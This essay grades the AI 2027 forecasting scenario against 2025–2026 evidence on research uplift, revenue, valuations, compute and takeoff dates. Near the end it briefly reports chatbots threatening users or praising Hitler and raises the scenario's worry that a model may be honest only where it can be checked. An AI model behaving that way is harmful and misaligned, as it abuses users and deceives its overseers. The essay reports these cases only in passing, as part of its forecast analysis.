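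METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, the sort of task that would have shown a large benefit. Another finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. People running several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

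*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Programmers gave those expectations before the coin flip, so the outcome could not have influenced them. Even 12% is small, but the difference is a hint that the experiment missed larger speed-ups, because programmers tended to keep out the tasks with the largest expected gains.

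Within a year, AI seems to have gone from slowing down the returning programmers to speeding them up. This supports the idea that uplift grew in 2025, but METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Surveys of people who use AI

The AI Futures Project compared METR's first trial with a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff gave a median estimate of 2x for coding uplift. It added that a 2x coding uplift implied much less than 2x for research as a whole, because computing power is limited. If coding is 40% of the work, doubling its speed would make research 1.25x as fast. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 1.25x in late October 2025, so this evidence suggests that AI progressed at about 0.75 times the forecast pace.

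There are good reasons to discount the survey. Anthropic's staff build and sell the product they were rating. The company's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which have the same median, came from heavy users. Their mean was above 3x, so a few people must have reported very large gains. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

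If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor as METR's programmers, the true coding uplift was about 1.34x and the research speed-up about 1.11x, which is below the scenario's value for April 2025. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies to people at an AI company who use agents all day. The survey could place AI anywhere from before the start of the forecast path to three quarters of the way along it, depending on how much a grader trusts the staff's answers.

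Surveys also measure different things. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling* reports median answers of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. People can use AI to build things they would not otherwise have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data, and this work may go many times faster but add only a little value. Value is closer to what the multiplier measures. However, only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they were probably more interested in AI than most.

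Counting code avoids asking people to judge their own speed, but it can also overstate the speedup. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at the company, a personal view that some colleagues dispute. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, but took longer to finish than when they couldn't.

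### How the authors arrived at 0.17

None of these sources measures research speed at a leading AI company in 2025, so the AI 2027 team had to grade this forecast by comparing their own estimates. AI 2027 came out before METR published its first trial. Afterward, the team decided that AI had sped up research less in early 2025 than they had thought. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for the start of the year.

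Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued that the speedup of AI research was the most important part of the forecast. He read the scoring to mean that uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted. Lifland replied that the 17% was a pace. The authors had looked up when the scenario reaches their current estimate of uplift and compared that date with the real one. Lifland wrote "17% slower", but that would put the estimate near the scenario's value for November 2025, and the authors say it was near the value for April.

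At a pace of 0.17, the 272 days from publication to the end of 2025 cover the scenario's first 46 days, to the middle of May. The scenario's multiplier at that point is about 1.16x, which is apparently the authors' estimate and a little over half of the forecast 30% speed-up. If Newman's reading were right, AI would have provided only 17% of the forecast speed-up, for a multiplier of about 1.05x. The forecast was still clearly too high, but by much less than the 17% figure suggests.

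Kokotajlo thought the authors were being harsh on themselves. He thought uplift rose about as steeply in 2025 as they had expected, but from a lower starting point. The AI Futures Project similarly told a reader that the forecast was arguably graded "unfairly harshly", though it was very uncertain about the true level of uplift.

### Whether a wrong starting point is slow progress

A wrong starting point and slow progress usually have very different consequences. At the end of 2025, AI was about seven and a half months behind the scenario on this measure. If the scenario's starting point was too high and AI then progresses at the forecast pace, the Superhuman Coder predicted for March 2027 arrives around November 2027. If AI really progresses at 0.17 times that pace, it arrives in late 2036. The method uses the measured pace to stretch all the remaining dates, so it treats an error about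 April 2025 as if it would recur every year.

A delay of seven and a half months therefore seems a fairer grade than a pace of 0.17. Kokotajlo's claim about the slope is harder to accept in full, because it depends on how far the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. The scenario's multiplier rises by 0.17 between April and December. If the true multiplier rose from 1.00x to 1.16x over those months, it made nearly all of the predicted gain, but if it started at 1.05x, it made only about two thirds. Both the April and December figures are guesses, and lowering only the April one makes the year's gain look larger.

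Repeated surveys help somewhat, since a steady bias would distort the level more than the trend. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to an average of 4x over the seven months to April 2026. By the 40% formula, 4x corresponds to a research speed-up of 1.43x, close to the scenario's 1.5x for early 2026. Unless the staff exaggerated more each time, uplift was evidently growing faster than a sixth of the forecast rate.

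Still, the mistake may not be only about timing. The 1.13x was a judgment of how useful early-2025 AI was, and METR's trial suggested that tools with those abilities helped experienced programmers less than nearly everyone believed. If the forecasters overestimated how much a given level of ability helps, they may have done the same for the AIs of 2027. An AI could then reach the scenario's time horizons on schedule but speed up research less than predicted. This may also explain why coding time horizons kept pace in 2025 while uplift fell so far behind, which puzzled one reader of the grading.

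## Checking revenue, valuation and computing power

An AI company's revenue, valuation and datacenter size are easier to check than how much AI speeds up its research, which nobody outside the company can observe. Companies disclose these figures or journalists find them out. AI 2027 predicted most of them well for 2025.

| Measure | Forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue over the year | $14 billion | About $13 billion |
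| Its annualized revenue at the end of the year | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Its valuation | $500 billion in June, $1 trillion around the turn of the year | $500 billion in October |
| Its datacenter power | 2 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Its computing power | 2.5 million H100-equivalents | About 1.7 million |
| Yearly datacenter spending, all companies | $400 billion | Probably somewhat more |
| Training compute of its latest public model | 10^27 FLOP | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 |

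The outcomes for the leading company are OpenAI's.

### Where the revenue forecast came from

Dean started from OpenAI's revenue, which was $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumed it would keep growing at a gradually falling rate. He expected agents, and eventually "drop-in remote workers", to attract subscribers who would pay high prices.

| Year | Revenue | Growth | Cost of computing |
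|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1 billion | | $1.8 billion |
| 2024 | $4 billion | 4x | $6 billion |
| 2025 | $14 billion | 3.5x | $16 billion |
| 2026 | $45 billion | 3.2x | $40 billion |
| 2027 | $140 billion | 3.1x | $100 billion |

FutureSearch, the outside forecasting firm, examined whether a company could reach $100 billion by mid-2027. It found that the time the fastest-growing companies took to go from $1 billion to $100 billion had been falling. Doing it in four years would be a record, but in line with that trend. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), FutureSearch called the target possible but uncertain, and expected the scenario's later developments to come much later than depicted.

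### OpenAI's revenue in 2025

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualized revenue at over $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* (2026). That is about 11% above the $18 billion the authors used in their grading. In the scenario, annualized revenue rises from $18 billion to $55 billion during 2026. At a steady growth rate, it would pass $20 billion in early February, so OpenAI was about five weeks ahead.

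The revenue OpenAI booked over the whole year is harder to establish. Tom's Hardware gives sales of $9 billion, based on investor data shared with the Financial Times in November 2025, but this appears to be a mistake. The same article has OpenAI spending $22 billion and losing 69 cents on every dollar that came in. If revenue is *R*, then

22 − *R* = 0.69*R*, so *R* = 22 / 1.69 = 13.

Revenue of $13 billion leaves a loss of $9 billion, which is probably where the $9 billion figure came from. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. That implies revenue of about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which is consistent with $13 billion for the whole year. However, the $13 billion is an estimate made before the year ended.

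Against Dean's $14 billion, OpenAI fell about 7% short. At the growth rate he forecast, that is a delay of about three weeks.

The revenue forecast was very good, with OpenAI five weeks early by one measure and three weeks late by the other. The measures differ partly because $18 billion was a low annualized figure for a year with $14 billion in revenue. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion, or 1.5 times what it had earned that year. At the same ratio, Dean's $14 billion would have become $21 billion, and OpenAI would have come in slightly below the forecast instead of slightly above it.

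AI 2027 also predicted in a footnote that the revenue of AI companies in general would triple over 2025, which was too low. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $6 billion to $20 billion. Anthropic's grew about tenfold, to $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their combined revenue grew slightly more than fourfold, from about $7 billion to $29 billion. Other forecasters did worse than AI 2027. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 predicted only about half of the leading companies' combined revenue.

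### Why one critic thought revenue was at 80%

Steve Newman, who had also misread the score for research uplift, wrote on his blog, Second Thoughts, that the revenue of leading AI companies was at 80% of the prediction. The authors had written that OpenAI was slightly ahead. Lifland explained in the comments that 80% was the average of the revenue and valuation scores, and that valuation had progressed at only 44% of the forecast pace. The revenue score must then have been about 116%, since (116 + 44) / 2 = 80. A five-week lead after nine months gives a similar figure, 113%.

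Kokotajlo objected to Newman's figure too, because he considers revenue "pretty directly related to real-world AI capabilities". Newman granted that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but thought it was low for AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied. He saw this as a sign that companies were having trouble putting AI to use.

In 2025, SWE-bench scores and research uplift were well behind the scenario while revenue was on schedule, so customers paid more for a given level of ability than AI 2027 predicted. Revenue is therefore a doubtful substitute for measuring ability directly. The results also suggest that difficulties in using AI held back sales less than the forecast assumed, at least in 2025.

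### Why the valuation came late

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The end of June was 88 days after publication and the middle of October was 195 days after, so OpenAI's valuation rose at 88/195, or about 45%, of the predicted pace. That is almost the same as the authors' figure of 44%.

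Revenue can grow on schedule while a valuation lags because a valuation also depends on what investors expect a company to earn in the future. In early 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 50 times its annualized revenue. AI 2027 predicted that the ratio would rise to about 56 by the end of the year ($1 trillion for a company with $18 billion in revenue). The ratio instead fell to 25 as OpenAI's revenue more than tripled.

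The scenario's high ratio makes sense within the story, because the leading company is less than two years from superintelligence and some investors would presumably see it coming. The real ratio suggests that investors in 2025 did not expect growth to last as long as it does in the scenario. They could be wrong, so the low valuation is evidence of what investors believed more than of technical progress.

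OpenAI is also a private company, so its official valuation changes only when somebody buys shares in a large deal. 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists the deals. In October 2025 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Its official valuation next rose in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The company presumably gained value between those dates, but no deal set a new official price. A grader who measured progress on 31 December 2025 would have found OpenAI still valued at $500 billion and calculated a pace of 88/272, or 0.32, instead of 0.45.

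The date of the $1 trillion forecast is also uncertain, and it affects the grade a good deal. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed the forecast among the things that happen "over the course of 2025", but Lifland dated it to April 2026 in his exchange on Newman's blog. If the scenario's valuation doubles between the end of June and the end of December 2025, it passes $852 billion in mid-November, and OpenAI's pace by the end of March 2026 was 0.63. If the doubling takes until the end of April 2026, the pace was 0.89.

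Lifland thought by then that valuations were about on trend, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had both passed $1 trillion on secondary markets, where investors trade stakes in private companies. One commenter preferred official valuations and didn't expect any company to reach $1 trillion before the end of June. The official figures seem the better basis for a grade, since secondary trades involve few shares and the forecast started from an official figure of $300 billion. By that standard, the valuation was several months behind the forecast.

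### Power and chips

OpenAI disclosed that its datacenter capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. AI 2027 forecast 2 GW for 2025, which was one of its most accurate predictions.

However, the forecast of 2 GW was derived from a forecast of 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI fell well short of that. Epoch AI estimated that 1.9 GW corresponded to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 68% of the forecast number, based on the specifications of Nvidia's hardware and assumptions about which generations OpenAI was renting. Dean had assumed that each H100-equivalent would need 750 watts in 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate implies about 1,100.

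Dean's supplement doesn't support the 2.5 million either. For the second half of 2025 and early 2026, it gives the leading company 9% of the world's 18 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 million. OpenAI slightly exceeded that. The scenario's larger number may have been a mistake or deliberately rounded up for the story. The prediction is a direct hit if graded on the supplement's figure, but a clear miss if graded on the scenario's. Readers saw the scenario's figure, so it counts as a miss by the standard applied to the time-horizon graph.

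The size of the miss depends on what counts as OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks that including the chips it uses for this would add about 25%, or at most 50%. Adding 25% brings the total to 2.1 million, and adding 50% brings it just up to the forecast. But OpenAI doesn't control those chips and couldn't train a model on them.

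AI 2027 also described datacenters that worked almost as a single site, connected by billions of dollars' worth of fiber cable, with $100 billion already spent on them. OpenAI mostly rents computing power from several cloud companies, so it has no comparable construction bill. As a rough estimate, at Dean's prices of $40,000 per H100-equivalent in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025, building everything OpenAI was using would have cost about $49 billion, half of the scenario's figure.

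OpenAI's actual spending on cloud computing in 2025 was reportedly $16 billion, the same as in Dean's table of costs and revenue. (Another table in his supplement has $12.5 billion.)

### Datacenter spending

AI 2027 forecast that the world would spend $400 billion on AI datacenters in 2025. There is no official total to compare this with, because the companies that spend the most don't separate AI from their other investments.

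Dean's starting figures can be used for a rough check. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta invested about $226 billion in 2024, and somewhat less than half of that went to AI servers. Epoch AI reports that capital spending by the large cloud companies grew 70% in 2025. At that rate, these four would have spent about $384 billion. Some of that paid for things unrelated to AI, but the total leaves out xAI, Oracle, the specialized cloud companies and all of China.

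A second check is to apply 70% growth to Dean's estimate of $270 billion for the world's spending on AI datacenters in 2024, which gives about $460 billion. The forecast of $400 billion was therefore probably somewhat low, and the doubling in the scenario's footnote was too high.

The worldwide supply of chips supports this. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then and that 12 to 16 million were running. This supply had tripled in a year, faster than the 2.25-fold yearly growth Dean had forecast, though apparently from a lower base than he thought.

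Those sales also make it likely that AI 2027 was right about the United States adding over 5 GW of power for AI during 2025. The roughly 13 million new H100-equivalents would draw about 10 GW at Dean's 750 watts each, or over 14 GW at OpenAI's 1,100 watts. For the prediction to hold, the US needed at most about half of this new capacity, and it probably had more, although some of the chips were still waiting to be installed at the end of the year.

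### The training run

AI 2027's clearest miss on computing power was how much would go into training a single model. In the scenario, OpenBrain's latest public model at the end of 2025 took 10^27 FLOP to train. The AI Futures Project wrote in its grading that, as far as it could tell, no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

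OpenAI has not published the size of that run. Dean estimated that its largest run of 2024, presumably the one for GPT-4.5, used 100,000 H100s for four months, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 15 times AI 2027's figure for GPT-4, compared with the 50 times it forecast. GPT-4.5 also came out before AI 2027, so if the project's guess is right, the largest run didn't grow in the period being graded, and the pace on this claim was close to zero.

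OpenAI almost certainly had enough computing power for a run of 10^27 FLOP. It had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the start of 2025 and 1.7 million at the end. An average of 1 million, working at 30% of capacity for a year, performs about

10^6 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 × 0.3 ≈ 10^28

operations. The forecast run would have taken a tenth of that. But Dean's method assigned all of the leading company's training over eight months to a single model, whereas a real company trains many models and abandons some of them. Its chips are also spread among sites that may not be connected well enough to work on one run. The project thinks that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all continue from the same base model. If so, OpenAI improved its models in 2025 mainly by training an existing one further, for instance with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for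 success.

The evidence for all of this is weak. The project describes its uncertainty as "extremely wide", and Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025. Outsiders estimate a run by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of capacity that the training used. They usually have to guess at least two of these, and the errors multiply. With 200,000 H100s instead of 100,000, and six months instead of four, Dean's estimate for the 2024 run would triple to about 9 × 10^26, which is close to the forecast. A company could have done a run of that size, and outsiders might not have noticed.

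There is also no agreed way to count the computing power used to train a model. Reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data can use as much as the original training. A grader who included them might conclude that GPT-5 used considerably more than GPT-4.5. The prediction was probably missed, but it can't be scored precisely.

### The targets for the end of 2026

AI 2027 predicts that the leading company will have $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation at the end of 2026. Anthropic, which earned less than half as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025, now leads on both measures.

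| Late 2026 | Annualized revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's leading company | $55 billion | $2.5 trillion | 45 |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | $2.2 trillion | 27 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $1.25 trillion | 25 |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to a filing with the US financial regulator reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company had announced $47 billion in May, so it probably passed $55 billion around July, about five months before the scenario's date. Counting from April 2025, it reached that level at about 1.35 times the scenario's pace.

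OpenAI's annualized revenue has stalled just below the target. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it did not change in two months and that the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had put the figure near $70 billion, citing people familiar with the company's finances. According to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, the later reduction to $50 billion was partly due to a different accounting treatment.

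Companies may calculate annualized revenue in different ways, so booked revenue is a useful check. Anthropic booked $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second (Wheatley 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*), which puts the second quarter at about $11.6 billion. Even if revenue stays at October's level, the fourth quarter will add another $20 billion. Those three quarters alone would total $48 billion, more than Dean's $45 billion for the whole of 2026. OpenAI's last three quarters come to about $29 billion by the same method, so it will very probably miss Dean's figure.

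Comparing the scenario with OpenAI for 2025 and Anthropic for 2026 makes the forecast easier to meet. AI 2027 had one company staying three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the AI Futures Project puts the real lead at zero to two months. But the revenue target applied to whichever company was leading, and Anthropic beat it by a wide margin. Its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion to $81 billion in less than two years. FutureSearch had thought that making the full climb to $100 billion in four years would be a record. Anthropic's growth may not last, and *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the same filing warns of a possible sharp slowdown.

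Relative to the scenario, the valuation again lags revenue, for the same reason as in 2025. Investors value Anthropic at about 27 times its annualized revenue, compared with 45 times in the scenario. At that ratio, Anthropic would be worth over $3.6 trillion.

Anthropic's shares now trade on a stock exchange, so its valuation no longer depends on occasional official prices, but the share price has swung widely, partly because only a small fraction of the company's shares are available to trade. Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each on 18 November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). The price fell to $73.85 a week later and closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技.

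News reports also disagree about what Anthropic is worth at a given share price. On 3 December, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave a valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion, while 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57 trillion at almost the same share price. Dividing each valuation by the share price gives about 18 billion shares for the first and 13 billion for the second. The higher count matches the valuation at the initial sale, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) described as "fully diluted", meaning that it included shares the company has promised but not yet issued, such as employees' stock options.

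On the fully diluted count, Anthropic has reached 88% of the $2.5 trillion target, and a share price of about $138 would meet it. On the lower count, it has reached 63%. Lifland has also given the scenario's valuation for December 2026 as $3 trillion, which would put Anthropic at 73% even on the fully diluted count.

Computing power is apparently growing at least as fast as forecast. In the scenario, OpenBrain's datacenters at least double during 2026, to 4 GW or more. Epoch AI collected outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, compared with $40 billion in Dean's table. Total investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, well above the $600 billion Dean expected.

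## Combining the results into one pace of progress

The individual results range from a pace of 0.17 for research uplift to slightly above 1 for revenue. On 12 February 2026 the AI Futures Project combined them and concluded that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends a good deal on how the group averaged the results, and the group has since raised it twice.

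### How fifteen scores became 65%

The grading estimates a pace of progress for each of 15 numerical predictions. It then sorts the predictions into categories, such as compute, and averages across the categories instead of across the 15 predictions. The result ranges from 58% to 66% depending on whether it uses means or medians, so the headline figure of 65% is near the top of the range.

Combining the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The difference arises because seven of the 15 concern compute, which gives compute 47% of the weight in a plain average.

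| Category | Number of predictions | Pace of each |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 7 | 1.0 |
| Revenue and valuation | 2 | 0.8 |
| Benchmarks and time horizons | 4 | 0.6 |
| Research uplift | 2 | 0.2 |

The plain average is

(7 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.2) / 15 = 11.4 / 15 = 0.76,

and the average of the four categories is

(1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.65.

The actual plain average of the fifteen scores, 0.75, also allows a rough estimate of how AI did on everything except compute. The fifteen scores add up to 11.25, and seven of them are for compute. The authors called compute growth "mostly on pace". If the compute scores averaged 1.0, the other eight add up to 4.25 and average 0.53. If the compute scores averaged 0.9, the other eight average 0.62.

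The authors prefer categories because they don't consider compute as central as the other areas. Most of their uncertainty about timelines is over how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capabilities directly. Another good reason, which they don't mention, is that the seven compute predictions overlap. The forecast for OpenBrain's power draw, for instance, follows from the forecast for its chips, so a plain average counts what is partly the same success several times.

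Averaging by category has the opposite fault, because it gives a small category as much weight as a large one. In the example, leaving out research uplift raises the category average from 0.65 to 0.80, a bigger change than leaving out any other category would make. Uplift is also the hardest of the four to measure, and its real score of 0.17 mostly reflects the authors' change of mind about early 2025. Reducing the weight of compute therefore gave more weight to uplift, which is an educated guess. I would still use categories, but 65% looks like a low estimate of the pace in 2025, and about 70% or 75% seems just as defensible.

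Neither kind of average pace gives the average arrival time, because a forecaster has to divide by the pace to estimate when something will happen. In the example, the four categories take 1, 1.25, 1.67 and 5 times as long as in the scenario. The average is 2.23 times as long, which corresponds to a pace of 0.45 instead of 0.65. If automated research has to wait for the slowest of the four, even 0.45 is too fast.

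### From 65% to a takeoff date

In the scenario, the takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. The authors calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The start of 2027 is 638 days after AI 2027 was published and the end of that year is 1,002 days after, so

638 / 0.65 = 982 days, or December 2027, and

1,002 / 0.65 = 1,542 days, or June 2029.

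The arithmetic is right. Other paces that the authors have reported would give quite different dates.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline, February 2026 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

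The choice of average moves the start of the takeoff by eleven months and the end by seventeen.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, used the same 65% to put the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, in 2028. This date is later probably because the
calculation started from the arrival of the scenario's Superhuman Coder, a similar milestone, in March 2027 rather than from January 1. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the time from publication to mid-March 2027 stretches to the beginning of April 2028.

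In February, the authors also adjusted for slower growth in the computing power used for training and in the number of human researchers. They first set up their AI Futures Model so that the takeoff fell on the stretched dates without this slowdown. Adding the slowdown moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model does not include AI speeding up chip design, which the authors say would shorten the takeoff. The later dates are therefore not clearly better than the stretched ones, because the adjustment accounts for a cause of delay but not for this speedup.

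A constant pace is a strong assumption. It stretches the takeoff from 12 months to over 18, although nothing measured in 2025 has much to do with how fast AI would improve once it was doing the research. Kokotajlo evidently did not accept this part of the extrapolation. At the time, he predicted that coding would be automated later than mid-2028 but that the takeoff would last only about a year.

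Progress might instead have fallen behind the scenario once and then kept up with it. At a pace of 0.65, the world was 95 days behind the scenario at the end of 2025 (35% of 272 days). If that delay stayed the same, the takeoff would run from April 2027 to April 2028. A pace of 65% in 2025 is therefore compatible with superintelligence in the spring of 2028 if the delay stays fixed, or the summer of 2029 if it keeps growing.

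### The corrections of July and August 2026

The AI Futures Project later added a note to its grading saying that, as of July 2026, more data had come in and a preliminary analysis suggested a pace of "more like 75%". In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of about 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method.

For the August range, the authors judged reality against the scenario's predictions for 2026, so the range is not a new grade for 2025. They removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark targets and the late-2025 compute targets. This took the poor SWE-bench result out of the average, but also several compute results that had been close to schedule, so it is not obvious whether the change raised or lowered the overall figure. They also graded the speed-up from publicly released AI separately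 from the speed-up inside companies, after previously using one estimate for both.

AI 2027's largest error in August was a prediction about public attention to AI. The survey its forecasters had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They thought AI had clearly become more prominent and wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but forecasters offer similar explanations for most of their misses.

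At face value, the figures mean that AI moved faster relative to the scenario in 2026 than in 2025. At an average pace of 0.65 from publication, AI covered 177 days of the scenario by the end of 2025, and at an average of 0.75 it covered 375 by 16 August 2026, 500 days after publication. It therefore covered 198 scenario days in the 228 real days between those dates, a pace of 0.87. The low and high ends of the August range give a pace of 0.76 and 1.20 for the same period.

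Some of this apparent acceleration could come from the change in what the authors graded, but some is surely real, because the leading company's revenue went from roughly on schedule to months ahead over the same period.

### Late-2025 predictions without numbers

The 65% figure excludes AI 2027's qualitative claims. The authors judged these one by one and found most of them on pace. The claims about late 2025 are more interesting than the ones about unreliable agents, because several could easily have been wrong.

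AI 2027 wrongly predicted that the leading American company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In their grading, the authors put the lead at two months at most. A reader complained that they had not named the leading company, and doubted that there was one, since different companies are ahead in different areas. The error matters for the ending in which OpenBrain slows down, because slowing down is much harder for a company whose rivals are only weeks behind.

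The same reader thought companies were releasing models about a month after they had them internally, and had understood the scenario to mean a gap of at least four months. The one-month estimate was partly a guess based on the release dates of two Claude models. But a short gap would also count against AI 2027, in which OpenBrain makes much of its progress out of public view.

The authors found that AI helped a lot with coding but not much with the rest of AI research. They rather generously considered this compatible with the scenario's Agent-1, which is "great at helping with AI research", because they had never claimed it would be great at every part.

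AI 2027 did better on dangerous abilities. It predicted that Agent-1 would be a good hacker and could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. By the time of the grading, OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capabilities to High, and Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, a stricter level in its safety policy. This was harder to predict than it now looks. In a forecasting survey by the website AI Digest, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise to High during 2025. According to Epoch AI, many respondents did not expect AI to give meaningful help to people without expertise.

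The authors thought AI was very strong at helping people hack but were unsure how well it hacked alone. This became clear two months later, when Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities without human help, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD (FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Update*, 2026). The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than from specific training by Anthropic, much as AI 2027 had described.

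The scenario also predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened people and Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. The authors call this "a potential counterexample". A footnote in AI 2027 limited the prediction to behavior that users did not encourage, and users encouraged some of Grok's behavior but not all of it. I would count the prediction as a miss, because the footnote was meant to exclude cases where people deliberately coax a chatbot into saying something terrible, and Grok's behavior went beyond that.

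Other claims about AI's character can't be graded yet. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers wonder whether their model is really honest or has only learned to be honest where they can check. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's grading pointed out that nobody can score such a claim until something goes wrong, and that "aligned" is so far "a claim, not a measurement". A high success rate on the qualitative predictions therefore doesn't cover the part of the scenario that its authors worry about most.

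### Outside gradings

AI Digest's survey is the most useful comparison, because it shows how other well-informed people did on similar questions. Its 421 respondents came mostly through X and the site's newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 can be scored the same way as AI 2027's benchmark targets, by measuring the actual gain as a share of the predicted gain.

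| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of the forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

(FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems.) The average share is 1.15, so AI progress on benchmarks was slightly faster than this group expected, though slower than AI 2027 predicted. SWE-bench was the only benchmark where progress fell short of both forecasts. The low aggregate for AI 2027 therefore mostly reflects how fast the scenario was, not a slow year for AI.

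The respondents did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculated that even from a more recent $6.4 billion, threefold growth, the high end of what many respondents considered, would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. AI 2027 also overestimated how much the public would care.

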